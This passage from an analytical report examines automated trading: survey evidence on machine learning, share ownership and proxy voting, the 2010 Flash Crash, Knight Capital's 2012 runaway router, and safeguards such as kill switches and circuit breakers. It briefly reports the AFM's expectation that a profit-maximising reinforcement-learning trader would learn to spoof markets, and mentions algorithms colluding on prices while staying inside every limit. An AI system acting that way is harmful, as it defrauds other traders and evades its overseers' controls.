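The AFM found that firms' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. A firm might say no when asked whether it used machine learning in its trading, but yes when asked whether its algorithms used a model's output to set a price or estimate volatility. This may be why Joly and Revue Banque disagreed about how common learning programs are, since a fixed trading rule that contains a regression can be described as a learning program or as a fixed rule.

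None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action best serves an objective such as profit. People would still choose the objective and the possible actions, but they wouldn't know beforehand which action the program would take. Most of the firms thought the technique might become promising. The AFM considers it likely that such a program would learn to manipulate the market, for instance by placing orders not meant to be filled to move the price, because the aim of maximising profit doesn't rule this out.

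The 80% to 100% range can't safely be applied to the whole market. The AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* covered only four firms and left out execution algorithms. The AFM warns that its findings don't represent HFT in general. It also reported a percentage of algorithms, not of trades. Multiplying ESMA's 60% by the AFM's 80% would therefore not give the share of European trading that uses machine learning.

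More recent sources add less new evidence than their dates suggest. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes machine learning in algorithmic trading as "now widespread", but its source for this is the 2023 study, which relied on answers that a handful of firms gave in 2022. The statement is probably true, given how quickly AI has improved since then, but it doesn't show how widely machine learning is used.

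For *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), the AFM surveyed 323 institutions and found that 53% used AI or aimed to do so within a year. Among proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, the figure was 72%. Institutions mainly used AI to analyse data and process information, though proprietary traders also used it to predict prices and improve their trading strategies. These percentages count firms, including some that hadn't started using AI, so a firm that used it only to summarise documents would count as much as one whose every order depended on a model's prediction.

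Fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread in April 2026, according to the AFM's study of capital markets, and people typically still designed the approvals that governed it. Agents also had to go through intermediaries such as brokers to reach an exchange, and pass the exchange's own access controls.

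## Who decides what algorithms trade, and who owns the shares

Even a careful measurement of the percentage of trading done by algorithms doesn't show who wanted to buy or sell the shares. Following one block of shares from its old owner to its new one helps show this.

### One sale in ten thousand trades

Suppose a pension fund's managers decide to sell one million shares in a company at about $10 each. The fund's broker gives the job to an execution algorithm, which splits the sale into 5,000 orders of 200 shares and places them over the day. A market maker's program buys each lot at $10.04, the price in Joly's example, and soon sells it at $10.06 to a second fund. That fund's managers have decided to buy a million shares, and their broker uses a similar algorithm.

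The exchange records 10,000 trades and a volume of two million shares. Programs placed the orders on both sides of every trade, so algorithms account for 100% of the trading, whether measured by trades, shares or money. But the shares moved because people at each of two funds made one decision. By evening, the first fund has a million fewer shares and the second has a million more. The market maker has bought as many shares as it sold, so its net position is zero.

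Extra middlemen would raise the volume without moving any more shares between the funds. If each lot passed through three market makers, the exchange would record four million shares, and with *k* market makers it would record *k* + 1 million. The same two funds would still have made the same two decisions, but an analyst who saw the volume double might wrongly conclude that machines had become more important in deciding who owned the company.

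The programs did determine when each lot was sold and at exactly what price. In this example the market maker keeps two cents a share, or $20,000 in all, which is 0.2% of the shares' value. Joly's two cents is only an illustration, but the results of Jane Street, an American trading firm, offer a rough check. According to Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of US equity market in 2024*, the firm traded an average of $2,407 billion of shares a month worldwide that year and had net revenues of $20.5 billion. That revenue equals about 0.07% of the value of the shares it traded that year. A market maker that earned this percentage on both buying and selling the pension fund's shares would make about $14,000.

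Even that is probably too high for a typical large company, because Jane Street's revenue also includes income from options and other trading. It may be too low for a small company whose shares seldom trade. Neither figure includes any fall in price that the sale causes when other traders notice a large seller. That fall can cost a fund more than the market maker does, and limiting it is the main reason to use an execution algorithm.

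The decision to sell matters far more. If the share price falls to $8 over the next year, the managers will have saved the fund about $2 million, a hundred times what the market maker earned. If it rises to $12, they will have cost the fund about as much, and a better trading algorithm couldn't have made up the loss.

Funds are also starting to delegate the choice of algorithm. For Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, researchers interviewed 253 people who trade shares for investment institutions in North America. Nearly 40% of these traders' business went through execution algorithms, and 36% of their desks used an "algo wheel", a tool that automatically distributes orders among brokers' algorithms. A program may therefore choose the algorithm that sells the pension fund's shares, but the managers have already decided which shares to sell.

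### Who holds the shares

India allows a comparison of trading and ownership in the same market and the same quarter. From April to June 2026, algorithms accounted for 57% of turnover in the cash market of the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE). The NSE's *India Ownership Tracker* (2026) gives the owners of the exchange's listed companies at the end of that June:

| Owner | Share of market value |
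|---|---|
| Private Indian promoters | 32.1% |
| Foreign portfolio investors | 15.1% |
| Indian mutual funds | 11.6% |
| Government | 9.8% |
| Individuals, directly | 9.5% |
| Foreign promoters | 8.9% |
| Banks, financial institutions and insurers | 5.3% |
| Others | 7.7% |

"Promoter" is the Indian term for the founders, families, parent companies and others who control a company, including the government where it has control. Promoters own 50.2% of the market, and their combined share changed by only about a fifth of a percentage point during the quarter. The exchange's turnover for the whole of 2025–26 was 261 trillion rupees, more than the June 2026 value of all the shares promoters didn't own. Much of the market's activity therefore consists of the same minority of shares changing hands repeatedly, while promoters keep their controlling stakes.

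Even record selling can change ownership only slightly. Foreign portfolio investors sold a net $15.1 billion of Indian shares that quarter, a quarterly record for them, and their share of the market fell by about 0.75 percentage points.

The table has no row for trading firms. Indian firms are presumably counted under "others", and foreign firms may be counted under foreign portfolio investors, along with overseas pension funds and many other institutions. Even if programs had picked every share in these two categories, that would be less than 23% of the market.

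American data separate these firms more clearly. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) reports that holdings of corporate shares totaled $111.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Households held 42%, foreign investors 18%, mutual funds 15%, exchange-traded funds 10% and pension funds 9%. Brokers and dealers, the category that covers market makers, held $140.9 billion, or 0.13%. The total includes shares that don't trade publicly, but the brokers' and dealers' holdings would still be just 0.17% of publicly traded American shares.

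These categories are imperfect too. The Federal Reserve calculates the household figure by subtracting everyone else's holdings from the total, so it includes the holdings of many hedge funds, some of which trade by algorithm. Trading firms may also hold shares through companies that aren't registered as brokers or dealers. But these problems can hardly explain such a wide gap between trading and owning. Jane Street alone accounted for more than 10% of North American share trading in 2024, according to Global Trading. In an average month, its worldwide trading was about 17 times the value of the shares that all American brokers and dealers held at the end of that year.

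Brokers' and dealers' holdings do not necessarily grow with trading volume. *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, puts US volume at 20 billion shares a day in February 2026, up 28% on a year earlier. Brokers' and dealers' holdings fell slightly during 2025.

### Why votes matter more than turnover

Shareholders control a company by voting at its meetings. They elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they vote on large mergers. To vote at a meeting, an investor generally has to own shares on a set day, called the record date. A market maker that buys and sells the company's shares 40 times on the record date gets no votes from those trades unless it still owns some shares at the end of the day, and market makers try to end the day with almost none.

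In the pension fund example, the second fund gains a million votes, while the market maker gains none despite taking part in every trade. For the same reason, Indian promoters can control many of the country's largest companies while rarely appearing in the turnover figures.

Index funds and quantitative funds are harder cases because they choose shares by rule, may hold them for years, and can vote them. The Economist's *The stockmarket is now run by computers, algorithms and passive managers*, from 2019, reported that index funds, exchange-traded funds and quantitative funds managed about 35% of American shares by value. Human fund managers managed 24%, and the rest belonged to owners who were harder to classify. The article concluded that "algorithms untethered from human decision-making are starting to call the shots".

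Index funds held most of this machine-run money, around $9 trillion, and other quantitative managers ran roughly $2 trillion. A committee or a published set of rules determines which companies an index fund buys, which leaves very little to the program that keeps the fund in line with its index. The program can't put more money into a well-run company than into a badly run one of the same size.

In India, algorithms carry out more than half of the trading, but passive mutual funds own just 2.1% of the market, according to the NSE. A country can therefore be far ahead in automating how people trade without being far ahead in automating what they own.

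Quantitative funds give programs more to decide. Many of those The Economist described chose shares by "factors", such as a recent rise in price or a high dividend, which people had taken from economic theory and tested against past data. Bridgewater, then the world's largest hedge fund, used algorithms to analyse data, but people selected the trades. Two Sigma and Renaissance went further and used machine learning to pick the shares. One investor said that quantitative investing used to begin with a hypothesis, whereas now "we start with the data and look for a hypothesis". People still chose the data and the aim of making a profit, but they might not know why the program picked a particular company.

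It is therefore doubtful whether such a fund meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, for much the same reason as the program that recognised wolves by the snow. Bryan Kelly, head of machine learning at the investment firm AQR, told The Economist that some purely machine-derived factors had seemed to work for a while but "turned out to be spurious". He pointed out that several decades of monthly returns provide only a few hundred data points. AI has improved enormously since 2019, and newer models can read company accounts and news as well as prices, so programs may now make more of these choices.

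### Who votes the funds' shares

An index fund's managers usually vote the shares it holds, but they don't have to. In December 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on the alternatives (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). A manager whose clients give informed consent may abstain or not vote at all. Under "mirror voting", the manager casts the fund's votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. Under "pass-through voting", the fund's investors state their preferences or pick a voting policy from a menu.

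Suppose index funds own 25% of a company, its founder owns 30%, and other investors own 45%. If everyone votes, the founder has 30% of the votes. If the index funds don't vote, the founder has 30 of the remaining 75, or 40%. The founder also gets 40% if the funds use mirror voting, which splits their votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. Either way, the funds would own a quarter of the company but have no control over it, and their automated ownership would increase the founder's control without giving any to a machine.

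Pass-through voting instead gives savers more say in how their funds' shares are voted. Almazora reports that 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion had joined the American fund company Vanguard's programme by the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 investors with $9 billion a year earlier. By value, 38% of the selections were for voting with each company's board, 28% were for the funds' own policy and 1% were for mirror voting. An investor who picks a policy once may influence votes at hundreds of companies without acting again, so a count of human actions would miss nearly all of this influence.

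Some firms influence shareholder votes without owning the shares. Many fund managers have relied on proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, which study the proposals at shareholder meetings and recommend how to vote. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, argued that these advisers can influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". Daly directs the SEC division that oversees investment managers and wants them to rely less on the advisers, so he has reason to emphasise their power. But if he is even partly right, a firm that neither owns nor trades a company's shares can have more control over the company than a trader responsible for a tenth of the trading in them.

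In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for votes at American companies and replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) reported that the business managed more than $7 trillion for clients and was the first major asset manager to do this. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), Proxy IQ will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

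Three thousand meetings a year is a tiny amount of activity. A high-frequency trading program makes that many trades in two seconds at the pace Joly gives, 1,500 a second. But shareholders can replace a company's board at a single meeting. Proxy IQ is a research tool if JPMorgan's portfolio managers examine its recommendations and often reject them. If they approve almost all of them unread, it effectively decides how the shares vote, even though people formally cast every vote. Fortune describes JPMorgan as relying "solely" on the platform, while Braswell and colleagues' description allows for portfolio managers to disagree with it.

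SEC chair Paul Atkins said in December that investment managers remain responsible for their proxy votes even when they take outside advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was talking about proxy advisers, but it would be odd if a manager could escape responsibility by building its own adviser. Holding the manager responsible would satisfy only part of the tracing condition, which also requires that someone responsible understands what the system can do.

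### Moving a price and setting it

Traders can also affect a company through its share price, without owning or voting its shares. A company with a high share price can raise money cheaply and use its shares to buy competitors. If its share price falls far enough, another company may take it over, or the directors may replace the chief executive. Fast traders who set prices would therefore help decide which companies grow, even if they sold all their shares by the evening. This is the main objection to judging their control by what they own.

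Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) tested part of this in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, using trades by 26 high-frequency firms in 120 shares on the American exchange Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. They treated the price at any moment, *p*, as the sum of two parts:

*p* = *m* + *s*

Here *m* is the price that reflects the available information, and changes to it are lasting. The other part, *s*, is a temporary error, such as a brief dip caused by a large sale. When the fast traders accepted other people's offers, they tended to buy before lasting rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against the temporary errors, which helped move prices towards *m*. Their own standing offers did worse because better-informed traders accepted them just before the price moved.

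So fast traders do shape prices, as the objection says. But the direction of their trading predicted price changes only over a few seconds, and it was related to public information such as economic news, market-wide price movements and imbalances between offers to buy and sell. They were often the first to react to information that other traders would soon react to.

Suppose bad news reduces the value of a $10 share to $9.50, and fast traders bring the price down in one second instead of the half minute slower traders would have taken. For about 30 seconds, the price is up to 50 cents lower than it would otherwise have been, which is worth a lot to anyone trading then. But this changes the average price over a full year of trading by less than a thousandth of a cent. A company that plans to sell new shares next spring will care much more about whether its price is nearer $10 or $9.50 over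 those months, and that depends on its profits and on what investors expect of them.

Algorithms that trade within seconds can still affect investors who hold shares for years. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, found that where there was more algorithmic trading, prices contained less information about companies' results in the weeks before they were announced. One explanation is that an investor who spends months studying a company now earns less from that research, because algorithms detect the investor's buying and raise the price before it is complete. If fewer investors do the research, fast traders could make prices less accurate for weeks without ever holding a share for more than a minute or choosing which companies deserve a high price.

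The objection applies more strongly to quantitative funds that hold shares for months. If many of them used similar models to choose companies, those models could affect which companies could raise money cheaply. That influence would come from what the funds wanted to own, so it could be large even if they traded very little.

### What trading profits show

Large profits don't necessarily show that machines are in charge. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that Jane Street made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than its nearest rival, JPMorgan, with only 3,500 employees. This suggests that fast, accurate trading is extremely valuable and that a few people can run a great deal of it. But part of the money came from the rising value of Jane Street's stakes in private companies, which has little to do with high-speed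 trading.

Long-term investors may be no worse off than before, despite the profits. The Economist cited a paper by Citadel Securities, another large market maker, which found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed sharply over a decade for small trades. For trades of up to $10 million, about the size of the pension fund's sale, the gap had mostly narrowed and at worst stayed the same. Citadel Securities has an obvious interest in this finding, but a market maker can earn more in total while charging less per share if it trades enough shares.

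People who trade frequently against these firms may do much worse. According to the website AskFuzz, a study by India's market regulator, SEBI, found that individual derivatives traders lost about 917 billion rupees in the financial year 2025–26. Foreign funds and firms trading with their own money made profits, and 99% of those profits came through entities that used algorithms. The losses moved a large amount of money from individuals to professional firms, but they didn't transfer ownership of any companies, because derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share.

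The capital belonging to Jane Street's owners grew from $3.8 billion to $29.9 billion in five years, according to Global Trading. Those owners are people, and they could later use that money to buy control of companies by buying shares that carry votes. They could do this without changing their share of trading.

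## Stopping and reversing automated trading

Two American failures, a market-wide crash in 2010 and one firm's runaway program in 2012, provide evidence on whether people can stop a trading program that goes wrong or undo what it has done. Figures for trading and ownership don't show this, because they mostly describe markets that are working normally.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* reports that the Dow Jones index of large companies dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the day in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010)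 reproduces an edited summary.

Worries about Greek government debt had helped push the Dow down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m., before the crash began. The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract worth roughly $55,000 whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so a large seller would find far fewer buyers than usual.

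At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. It chose to use an execution algorithm rather than hire an intermediary or enter the orders by hand, and set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

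The 9% rule explains much of the difference. If traders exchanged *V* contracts in one minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 0.09*V* in the next. On the three previous days *V* averaged about 5,900, and the sale would have taken around 2 hours and 20 minutes at that rate. Finishing in 20 minutes required an average *V* of about 42,000. Much of that afternoon's volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and the rule made the algorithm sell faster in response. A volume target can seem prudent because heavy trading often means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume of this kind is not a sign of them.

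High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs were among the first buyers. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had accumulated a net 3,300 contracts or so. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini's price fell by 3%.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped a further 1.7% in those seconds. Standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

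At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. No one made that decision at the time. The exchange had programmed the halt to prevent a chain reaction among stop orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a given level. The halt begins if such a chain would move the E-mini's price more than six index points, or about 0.6%, in either direction. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning.

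The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. It had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23. The halt probably helped, because it gave buyers time to respond to the lower price. But a single case can't show how much further the price would have fallen without the halt, and by then the E-mini was cheap enough to attract buyers anyway.

Nobody stopped the selling algorithm. It sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell and the other 40,000 as it rose rapidly, finishing by about 2:51. The whole order was about 1.5% of the 5.1 million contracts traded that day. Its share of activity would therefore not have shown its importance, which came from the speed of the selling and the shortage of buyers.

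### What the high-frequency traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines the part high-frequency traders played in the crash. The researchers had records of every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May, including the accounts that bought and sold, the price, the time to the nearest second, and which side accepted the other's standing offer. Their early results informed the regulators' report, so the paper and that report are not fully independent.

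They sorted the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May into six groups:

| Type of trader | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
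| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Fundamental buyers and sellers ended the day with a position equal to at least 15% of their own trading. Opportunistic traders moved in and out of larger positions than market makers did, for example to profit from price gaps between markets. High-frequency traders' share of volume fell on the day of the crash, so anyone measuring their influence by that share would have concluded that they mattered less than usual.

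Those 16 accounts made about a third of all trades by volume on 3 to 5 May, when around 2.4 million contracts changed hands each day. Yet their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts in either direction. This is partly a result of how the study selected them. Kirilenko and colleagues counted an account as a high-frequency trader or market maker only if it kept a small position relative to its trading on those same days. They then classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders.

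In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues required that an account's position typically stray from its closing level during the day by no more than 0.5% of the account's daily volume. For 16 accounts that together traded about 820,000 contracts a day, that allows a combined swing of only a few thousand contracts. The small positions on 6 May are more informative, because the researchers had chosen the accounts by their earlier behaviour and the definition did not require them to keep their positions small during a crash.

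To find out whether these traders behaved differently as prices fell, the researchers related each second's change in their combined position to recent prices:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here *y* is the group's net position, *p* is the price in ticks (the smallest possible price steps) and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. The estimate of δ was −0.005, so the high-frequency traders shed about 0.5% of their position each second and half of it in about 140 seconds. The estimate of β₀ on the three ordinary days was 32, so they bought 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick than in a second when it didn't move. Market makers bought about 14 fewer, as one would expect of firms that wait for others to accept their offers.

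While prices were collapsing, nearly all the high-frequency traders' coefficients were statistically indistinguishable from those at other times. The simplest reading is that the programs traded during the crash roughly as they did every day. However, the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and a test on so little data could miss a moderate change.

High-frequency traders' everyday behaviour could still make a crash worse. Suppose that offers to buy only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00 and people keep selling. High-frequency traders sell those last 100 contracts and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at that lower price and make $1,250 between them. On 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 34% of the buying that accepted someone else's offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before a price rise. The pattern for sales before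 price falls was similar.

In a calm market this only brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that in a falling market it imposes losses on slower market makers, who then hold less and eventually withdraw. They couldn't measure these losses directly because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results, so this step in their argument relies more on theory than the rest does.

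The earlier version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 84,000 contracts on net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The gap of 34,000 was more than eight times the largest position the high-frequency traders normally held, so they were unlikely to absorb it. The 2017 version is more cautious. It reports that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell, and it avoids causal claims because positions and prices affect each other.

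Accounts also differ on the order that set off the crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's algorithm never accepted other traders' standing offers, which would make it a fairly patient seller. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

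### Which trades the exchanges undid

The damage to individual shares continued after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move. People at each firm then had to decide whether the prices were real, how much the firm could afford to lose and whether to carry on. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual shares. This is fairly direct evidence on whether markets could do without automated trading, at least at short notice.

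In some shares, the only offers left were "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. Market makers who had to quote a price at all times used these to meet that obligation without really trading. Automatic orders to sell at any price therefore went through at a penny. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and exchange-traded funds, were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Many of these came from individual investors' orders.

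After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel all of those trades. The cutoff was sharp and somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a share had been worth $40 at 2:40. If an investor's automatic order had sold it at $15, the exchanges cancelled the sale. If the order had sold it at $17, the sale stood, and the investor had lost $23 on a share that was probably worth about $40 again by 3:00, when the market had recovered. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand than they cancelled.

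Cancelling trades can also make a crash worse. Suppose a trader had bought that share at $15 and resold it at $30. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would have sold a share it didn't own. Buying a replacement at $40 would turn its $15 profit into a $10 loss. Firms told the regulators that uncertainty about cancellations was one reason they were less willing to trade on 6 May, when the market most needed buyers. The SEC later approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel.

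### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

No single firm could have stopped all of the thousands of traders involved in the Flash Crash, but Knight Capital only had to stop its own program. Knight was one of the largest American brokers and handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

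The program was a router that filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The new code used the same setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

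While processing 212 small orders, the router made about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. By the time Knight stopped it 45 minutes later, the firm had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders.

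Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault and tried to fix it throughout the 45 minutes, while the router was still trading. At one point they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They would have done much better to disconnect the router first and look for the cause afterwards.

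In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. Neither Knight nor its customers wanted these price moves, and Knight had the largest share of trading at a time when it had lost control of its own orders.

Knight couldn't undo the error by turning off the router, because other people already owned the shares it had sold and had the money it had paid. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, and it later paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with another trading firm the July after the error.

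### Limits before, during and after a trade

Regulators and exchanges now use several kinds of safeguard, which act at different points in the life of an order. Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange. EU rules require trading firms to have five:

- a price collar, which blocks orders priced too far from a set level
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum number of shares or contracts in an order
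- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on how often an algorithm can repeat a trade automatically

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the EU regulator expects these limits to work. A soft block warns a trader, who may override it, while a hard block stops the order. Traders must not be able to get around a hard block by changing the limit themselves or splitting the order, and any change to it should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. By this standard, Knight's $2 million limit was neither hard nor soft, because it didn't block anything or produce a warning.

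ESMA also expects firms to limit the size of both a customer's original order and the smaller orders an algorithm makes from it, because each smaller order can look harmless. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and a faulty program sends 5,000 orders for 200 shares each, a limit of 500 shares per order would let all of them through, and the firm would buy a million shares. A limit of 1,000 shares on the total would stop the program after the fifth order.

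If an algorithm gets past these limits, the firm needs a kill switch, which cancels the algorithm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Stopping an algorithm can be harder when another company runs it, so ESMA wants firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. A kill switch can't reverse trades the algorithm has already made.

Exchanges have their own safeguards, which don't depend on the firm noticing its mistake. A price band prevents trades outside a set range but lets trading continue within it. A circuit breaker pauses trading. The American market-wide circuit breakers weren't triggered on 6 May 2010, because the indices didn't fall far enough. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that required every US exchange to stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The regulators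 also suggested price bands, which could prevent a trade at a penny, and American exchanges later adopted them.

Kirilenko and colleagues favour more use of short trading pauses followed by an auction, like the one that halted the E-mini. They prefer these to a tax on trading or a limit on messages, because fast firms would pass the extra cost on to slower traders. They admit that pauses are harder to coordinate for shares than for the E-mini, which trades on only one exchange.

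A rule requiring limits doesn't guarantee that a firm has a working one. The SEC had adopted its own requirement for pre-trade limits in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight's failure. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the requirement, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate, believing that the firm complied.

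ESMA's briefing suggests this problem has become less serious but hasn't gone away. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms applied their pre-trade limits. Most firms had built the limits into their trading, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing doesn't give the number of firms with weak limits. Its guidance isn't binding, although the underlying rules are.

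### Whether people can control something faster than they are

People can control automated trading without approving each trade, which they have long been too slow to do. No person could have watched 27,000 contracts change hands in 14 seconds and decided which trades to allow.

But people can also exercise control through limits they set beforehand. The exchange's staff chose the six-point range and the five-second halt, and a computer applied them on 6 May faster than any person could have. A household has this kind of control when it sets a thermostat, and Baum and colleagues recommend it for AI agents. Speed alone doesn't explain Knight's failure. Its staff had 89 minutes of warning e-mails before the market opened and 45 minutes afterwards, but they lacked an automatic limit and a rule for when to disconnect. The rule alone wouldn't have been enough, because the firm might have lost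 around $20 million even if someone had disconnected the router within two minutes.

The objection is stronger for failures that nobody has foreseen, and Knight again provides some evidence. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. These changes might have prevented a repeat of the accident, but they did nothing about a faulty router ten months later. The SEC criticised Knight for trying to prevent only "the exact problem at hand".

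A limit that reacts to a foreseeable symptom can work even when nobody foresaw the cause. At Knight, a cap on the firm's total position, connected to the router, would have stopped the orders without anyone having to predict that an abandoned function would run again on one of eight servers. The exchange designed its five-second halt for chains of stop orders, but the halt interrupted a fall that had begun with one large sale and an unusual shortage of buyers. These examples give some reason to think that broad limits on price and position work better against surprises than fixes for particular faults, though they are only two cases and the cap at Knight is hypothetical.

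Limits can also interact in ways their designers didn't expect. On 6 May, each firm's automatic pause was a sensible precaution for that firm, but when many firms paused at once, some shares had no real buyers left. According to an earlier SEC study of the steep fall in US share prices on 27 October 1997, concern that the market might close early was one of several possible factors that made prices fall faster. Presumably, investors hurried to sell while they still could. The study noted that the fall was too small to be a true test of circuit breakers.

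Tests run before trading begins have a similar weakness, because someone has to choose what to test for. EU rules require a firm's systems to cope with twice their peak volume of messages or trades from the previous six months. During the Flash Crash, the number of E-minis traded per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier that day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the six-month peak may be very high, but they suggest that doubling a past volume may not be enough.

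Programs that learn make outcomes harder to foresee. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a large, untested change in an algorithm's behaviour, and it lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt firms to consider a new test. Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, a requirement that resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. A general understanding may be enough for a program that follows a fixed rule, but it is less clearly enough for a model with a thousand inputs.

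All these safeguards work only when a failure produces an unusual price, position or number of orders. An algorithm that did harm while staying inside every limit, such as one that had learned to keep prices high alongside its competitors, would not trigger a circuit breaker. The exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini after it fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. If a fault had moved the price by the same amount over three months, people would have had plenty of time to intervene, but no automatic limit would have alerted them.

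## Bot traffic: what is counted, what bots decide and who can shut them out

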